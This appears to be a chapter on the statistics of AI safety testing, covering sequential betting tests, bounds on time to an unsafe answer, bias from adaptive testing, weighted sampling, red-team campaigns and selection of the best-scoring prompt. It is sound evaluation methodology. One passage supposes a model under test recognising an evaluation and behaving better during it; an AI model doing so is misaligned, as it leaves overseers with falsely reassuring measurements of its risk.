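*Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) gives a more general method based on an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with one dollar and, before each shuffle, bets on whether it will do at least as well as the real result. If b of the first m shuffles did at least as well, then under the null hypothesis the next one will too with probability (b+1)/(m+2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. That probability sets fair odds for the bet.

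At fair odds, no strategy makes money on average, so the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. This result is known as Ville's inequality. The p-value is 1 divided by the gambler's highest wealth so far, and it is valid whenever the analyst stops, even for an unplanned reason.

The simplest strategy is to bet everything that the next shuffle will not be extreme. After m shuffles with none extreme, the gambler has m+1 dollars, and the p-value is 1/(m+1), as in the add-one formula. The gambler loses all the money at the first extreme shuffle. If that is shuffle number t, the p-value stays at 1/t, as in Besag and Clifford's method with h = 1.

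A more cautious strategy mixes many smaller bets, and its wealth after m shuffles is

(1 − F(b; m+1, c))/c

Here F(b; m+1, c) is the probability of at most b successes in m+1 independent tries that each succeed with probability c, and the analyst sets c slightly below the significance level. At the 5% level with c = 4%, the test rejects after 39 shuffles if none is extreme, whereas a test with a fixed number of shuffles could reject after 19. However, the analyst can continue this test for as long as the result is unclear. If u is below c, the test is certain to reject eventually, so two analysts with different random seeds will reach the same decision if both keep going.

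Fischer and Ramdas tried this strategy on a medical trial in which 18 of 32 treated patients and 5 of 21 untreated ones had a good outcome. The exact p-value is 2.6%. They ran the sequential test 1,000 times with c = 4.75%, and it rejected every time, after a median of 97 shuffles. Besag and Clifford's method with h = 10 and at most 200 shuffles failed to reject in 3 of 1,000 runs. In simulations, the betting tests had nearly as much power at the 5% level as a test with a fixed 1,000 shuffles. But the fixed test usually gave smaller p-values, so it is better for someone who wants a small p-value as well as a decision.

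A similar bet can show that a model's failure rate is below 1%. The gambler bets that the rate is 0.2% rather than 1%, so their wealth is multiplied by 0.998/0.99 after each pass and by 0.2 after each failure. They break even on average if the true rate is 1% and lose money on average if it is higher. If the wealth reaches 20 dollars, the developer can claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

| Failures so far | Trials needed, number fixed in advance | Trials needed, betting |
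|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | 775 |

The betting test needs about a quarter more trials, but the developer can check after every one of them.

### How many answers before an unsafe one

A tester can also study t itself. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) predict how many answers a model will give to a prompt before one is unsafe. For each new prompt they compute a lower bound L, chosen so that the first unsafe answer comes at answer L or later for at least 90% of prompts. If a model's answers to a prompt are independent and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, the ideal L is 106, because 105 answers include an unsafe one about 10% of the time.

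The difficulty is that most prompts produce no unsafe answer within any affordable number of tries. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while most of the patients are still alive, and Davidov and colleagues borrow methods from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with such data. They proceed as follows:

1. Train a model on one set of prompts to predict, from the text of a prompt, how soon an unsafe answer is likely.
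2. Take a second set of prompts. Give each one either a full budget of answers, based on the prediction, or no budget at all. Decide at random, using a known probability for each prompt.
3. Generate the answers and record which prompts failed before the predicted bound.
4. Weight each of these failures by one divided by the prompt's probability of getting a budget. Then choose the least cautious bound for which the weighted failure share is at most 10%.

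The budgets may depend on the prompts but not on the answers. If a tester abandons a prompt whenever its answers start to look worrying, the prompts that use their full budgets will be mostly safe ones, and L will be too high. The answers to a single prompt can depend on one another in any way, so the method can cover an attacker who changes tactics after each answer, but the prompts must be independent draws from the same source.

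Davidov and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, using as prompts the first halves of 99,442 sentences from a collection made for measuring toxicity. They generated about 30 million answers and used an automatic classifier to judge them. L held for close to 90% of prompts at every budget they tried. A simpler scheme, which set budgets without regard to the prompts, gave invalid bounds when budgets were small.

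The guarantee applies to all prompts taken together, so a tester can't pick out the prompts with the highest values of L and expect 90% of those bounds to hold. The guarantee also relies on the classifier, since people didn't check the labels.

### Following up a failure

Suppose 300 of the 3,000 prompts in a bank's pool contain a long email thread. The chatbot fails on 5% of trials with these prompts and on 0.1% of trials with the other 2,700, so the failure rate for a random prompt is 0.59%. A tester draws 100 prompts at random, sees one failure, on a long prompt, and runs 200 more trials with long prompts. Those trials will produce about ten more failures, and the tester will report a failure rate of nearly 4%, more than six times the true rate for the pool.

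About 39% of testers would see a long prompt fail in their first 100 trials. If the other testers draw their remaining 200 prompts at random, the average rate reported across all testers is still about 1.7%, three times the true rate.

Changing a test in response to early results can also make the estimated failure rate too low. If long prompts fail 5% of the time, a tester who tries 20 of them will see no failures 36% of the time. The tester may then drop long prompts and use the remaining trials on short ones, which hardly ever fail. If testers run 200 more long prompts only when at least one of the first 20 fails, their estimates for long prompts average 3.4%. The average is below 5% because the extra trials dilute an unusually high early failure rate, but testers who see no early failures never run the trials that would correct their estimate.

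Statisticians study such choices as "multi-armed bandit" problems, named after a gambler choosing which of several slot machines to play. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) explains that the average for each machine tends to be too low if the gambler plays more on the machines that have paid best. But stopping when an average is high, or reporting only the machine with the best average, pushes the result upward. For a tester looking for failures, each failure counts as a payout, so whether the measured failure rate is too low or too high depends on how the tester combines these practices. A larger sample can help, and *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019) derives conditions under which the average still approaches the true value as data accumulate.

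### Weighting by the chance of selection

A tester can concentrate on risky prompts without biasing the estimate by drawing prompts at random with known probabilities and correcting for them. The estimate is the average over the m trials of

z/(N × q)

where z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, N is the number of prompts in the pool, and q is the probability with which the tester drew that prompt. The method is similar to the σ₀ repair for permutations in that it works only if the analyst knows the rule behind the draws.

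Suppose the tester flips a coin before each trial and draws a long prompt for heads and a short one for tails. Each long prompt has a 1 in 600 chance of being drawn, so a failure on it counts as 600/3,000, or 0.2. A failure on a short prompt counts as 1.8. In 200 trials, the tester expects five failures on long prompts and 0.1 on short ones. The weighted total is 5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 1.18, and dividing by 200 gives 0.59%, the correct rate. This estimate is as precise as one from about 450 purely random trials, because the tester runs more of the trials on long prompts, which fail more often.

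The tester can change the probabilities after every answer, as long as they are set before the next draw and every prompt keeps some chance of selection. No weight can make up for a prompt that could never be drawn. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because they give single failures very large weights. If only 1% of trials used short prompts, one failure on a short prompt would count as 90 failures and add 45 percentage points to an estimate from 200 trials.

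*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses this idea to estimate a model's score on a large benchmark from a small part of the questions. Its method, Factorized Active Querying, uses earlier models' results to estimate a few numbers describing each question, such as how much the question depends on a particular skill. It then predicts from these numbers which questions a new model will get right. The method is more likely to choose questions whose results are uncertain or would improve the predictions, and it updates the predictions after every answer.

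The estimate is the average prediction over the whole benchmark plus a correction for each question asked. The correction is the actual result minus the predicted one, divided by N × q. Poor predictions make the corrections larger and the confidence interval wider, but the estimate is still unbiased. By default, 5% of the selection probability is spread evenly over all the questions, so the weight 1/(N × q) can't exceed 20.

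Wu and colleagues tested the method on stored results for about 4,400 models, using the older half as history and the newer half as new models. With complete histories, the method was as precise as random sampling with four to five times as many questions. On a benchmark of 12,000 questions, for example, 1,500 chosen questions were as precise as about 7,500 random ones. The 95% intervals contained the full-benchmark score close to 95% of the time, falling short by less than one percentage point when the fewest questions were asked. The gains were much smaller with little history, and the method can't be expected to beat random sampling when it has no useful information about the questions.

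The method estimates the score on that particular benchmark, so the result doesn't extend to live use. The interval also relies on a large-sample approximation, which is a problem when failures are rare. If the method predicts almost no failures and none occur, the interval will have almost no width, like the standard interval after a run with no failures. Wu and colleagues also calculated an interval with an exact guarantee, using a standard inequality and 1,200 questions. It extended 157 percentage points on either side of the estimate, so it included every possible score.

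A simpler rule gives a usable bound when every trial passes. For each trial, the tester draws a prompt at random from the whole pool with probability r, and otherwise picks any prompt that looks likely to fail. Whatever the earlier results, the next trial fails with probability at least r × θ. The probability that m trials all pass is therefore at most (1 − rθ)^m, and the 95% bound on θ is the usual Clopper–Pearson bound divided by r. With 300 passing trials and r = 1/2, the bound is 1.99%, about the same as for 150 purely random trials. The other 150 or so trials, which the tester chose freely, don't lower the bound, but they may reveal a failure that random trials would miss.

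### A fresh sample after the search

Testers often haven't recorded selection probabilities, and a person following a hunch couldn't state them anyway. Testers can still draw a new random sample after the search and calculate the failure rate from that sample alone. In the bank's case, the tester could report that long prompts often cause failures and, separately, give the failure rate in 300 new random trials.

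The first 100 random trials would also give an unbiased estimate if the tester had planned to count only those. That estimate averages 0.59% over all testers, including those who went on to investigate long prompts. The bias comes from adding the 200 chosen trials to the total without weighting them.

A fresh sample has to come after the last change to the model. If the bank uses the search results to improve the chatbot, failure rates measured before the change describe only the earlier version.

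### Campaigns as trials

A random sample of written prompts provides little evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve. Testing that requires an adaptive search. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each in response to the last answer, has run one trial, not a hundred. Each trial is therefore a campaign, a complete run of the search against the model. To run another, the tester starts again with a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from earlier campaigns.

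Suppose five campaigns of 100 prompts each find no failures. Counting each prompt as a trial would give 500 clean trials, an add-one figure of 0.20% and a 95% upper bound of 0.60%. Counting each campaign as a trial gives m = 5, an add-one figure of 1/6, or 17%, and a bound of 45%. The campaign figures refer to the chance that another campaign of the same kind would find a failure. To bring that bound below 1%, the tester would need 299 clean campaigns. If all five operators had the same training and tried the same ideas, there would be fewer than five independent trials, which is the same problem that arises with prompt families.

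Five campaigns can still be strong evidence if they reliably distinguish unsafe models from acceptable ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign that finds no failures then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, and five such campaigns divide them by 59,049. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to match a single campaign with no failures when the two candidate failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%.

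This is consistent with the bound of 45%. Five clean campaigns nearly rule out a 90% chance of success for the next one, but if each campaign had a 20% chance, all five would still fail about a third of the time.

A high success rate on unsafe models doesn't by itself make a clean campaign strong evidence. If the campaign finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models but also in 85% of acceptable ones, five clean campaigns divide the odds that the model is unsafe by only 7.6, less than one clean campaign did in the previous example.

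Kaur recommends measuring how often a campaign succeeds against unsafe models by running it on a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Laboratories routinely build such models, Kaur notes, but almost never report the campaign's success rate against them. A few runs won't measure that rate precisely. If a campaign succeeds in nine of ten runs against the control, its true rate could still be as low as 61% at 95% confidence. A clean campaign would then divide the odds that the model under test is unsafe by only 2.3, assuming a 10% success rate against acceptable models. The control will also make the campaign look too effective if the model under test can recognise an evaluation and behave better during it.

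### Choosing the system that scored best

Developers also change the system in response to test results. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 prompts in a pool always cause a failure, and a random sample of 300 contains six of them. The developer makes the model refuse those six prompts and runs the same 300 again. Every trial passes, and the formulas give an add-one figure of 0.33% and an upper bound of 0.99%. But 54 bad prompts remain in the pool, so the failure rate across the whole pool is 1.8%. A new sample of 300 from the unused prompts would contain about six failures.

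Reporting only the best of several versions can have a similar effect, even if nobody fixes particular prompts. Suppose a developer writes ten versions of a chatbot's instructions, each with a true failure rate of 2%, runs 300 trials of each, and reports the version with the fewest failures. If the results are independent, that version's raw failure rate averages 0.87%. Its add-one estimate averages 1.2%, which is still too low even though the formula is meant to give a high estimate. The 95% upper bound falls below the true rate 15% of the time for the best of ten, compared with 1.7% for a single version. Running all ten versions on the same prompts would usually make their scores more alike and reduce the effect.

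A Bonferroni correction works if the developer fixed the ten versions in advance. Using a 99.5% bound for each version leaves at most a 5% chance that any of the ten bounds is too low. After a clean run of 300, the 99.5% bound is 1.75%, compared with 0.99% for a 95% bound. If an automated search writes each new version in response to earlier scores, the correction would also have to cover every version the search might have written after different results.

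Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a reporting method for such searches, called SIREN. It starts after the search has ended and left a shortlist of candidate prompts or programs, and it uses test questions that the search never saw:

1. Split the questions at random into two halves.
2. Score every candidate on one half, and turn the scores into weights that favor the better candidates.
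3. Apply these weights to the candidates' scores on the other half.
4. Repeat with ten different splits and average the results.
5. Calculate a confidence interval with a bootstrap that reweights the questions. It allows for a question's effect on both the choice of weights and the final score.

Zhang and colleagues ran searches for 11 open models on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used two search methods and four budgets, giving 176 combinations. They compared SIREN with the common practice of scoring the whole shortlist on all the test questions and reporting the highest score. The table gives each approach's average difference from a reference score, in percentage points, and the number of cases in which it agreed with the reference about whether tuning had improved on the default prompt.

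| Subject and search method | Highest score, difference | SIREN, difference | Highest score, agreement | SIREN, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Maths, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

The table makes the highest score look much worse than it was, because the reference score uses SIREN's own weighting rule. That rule gives two candidates that score 40% and 30% weights of 52.5% and 47.5%, so the reference score is close to a plain average of the shortlist. But a developer who intends to release the best candidate wants to know how that candidate will do on new questions.

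Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on new data and found almost equal average errors, 0.22 percentage points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both were right about the effect of tuning in 165 of the 176 cases. Most of the three-point gap for maths therefore arises because the two methods measure different things, not because of selection bias. That bias was probably small because the searches used separate questions, so the test questions were used only to pick a winner from the shortlist. In a controlled simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the bias grew with the number of candidates.

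SIREN's gentle weights do make the confidence intervals more reliable when candidates are nearly tied. In another simulation, picking a single winner in each split reduced the coverage of 95% intervals to 89.8% in the worst case, while coverage with SIREN's weights stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%. The guarantee holds for a fixed shortlist, so it doesn't cover the chance that a second search would produce better or worse candidates.

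A simpler method works for a developer who needs only a failure rate for one released system. The developer finishes the search, chooses the system, and runs it once on a new random sample, and the usual formulas then apply. If the developer dislikes the result, changes the system and runs the same sample again, that sample has become part of the search and the usual formulas no longer apply.
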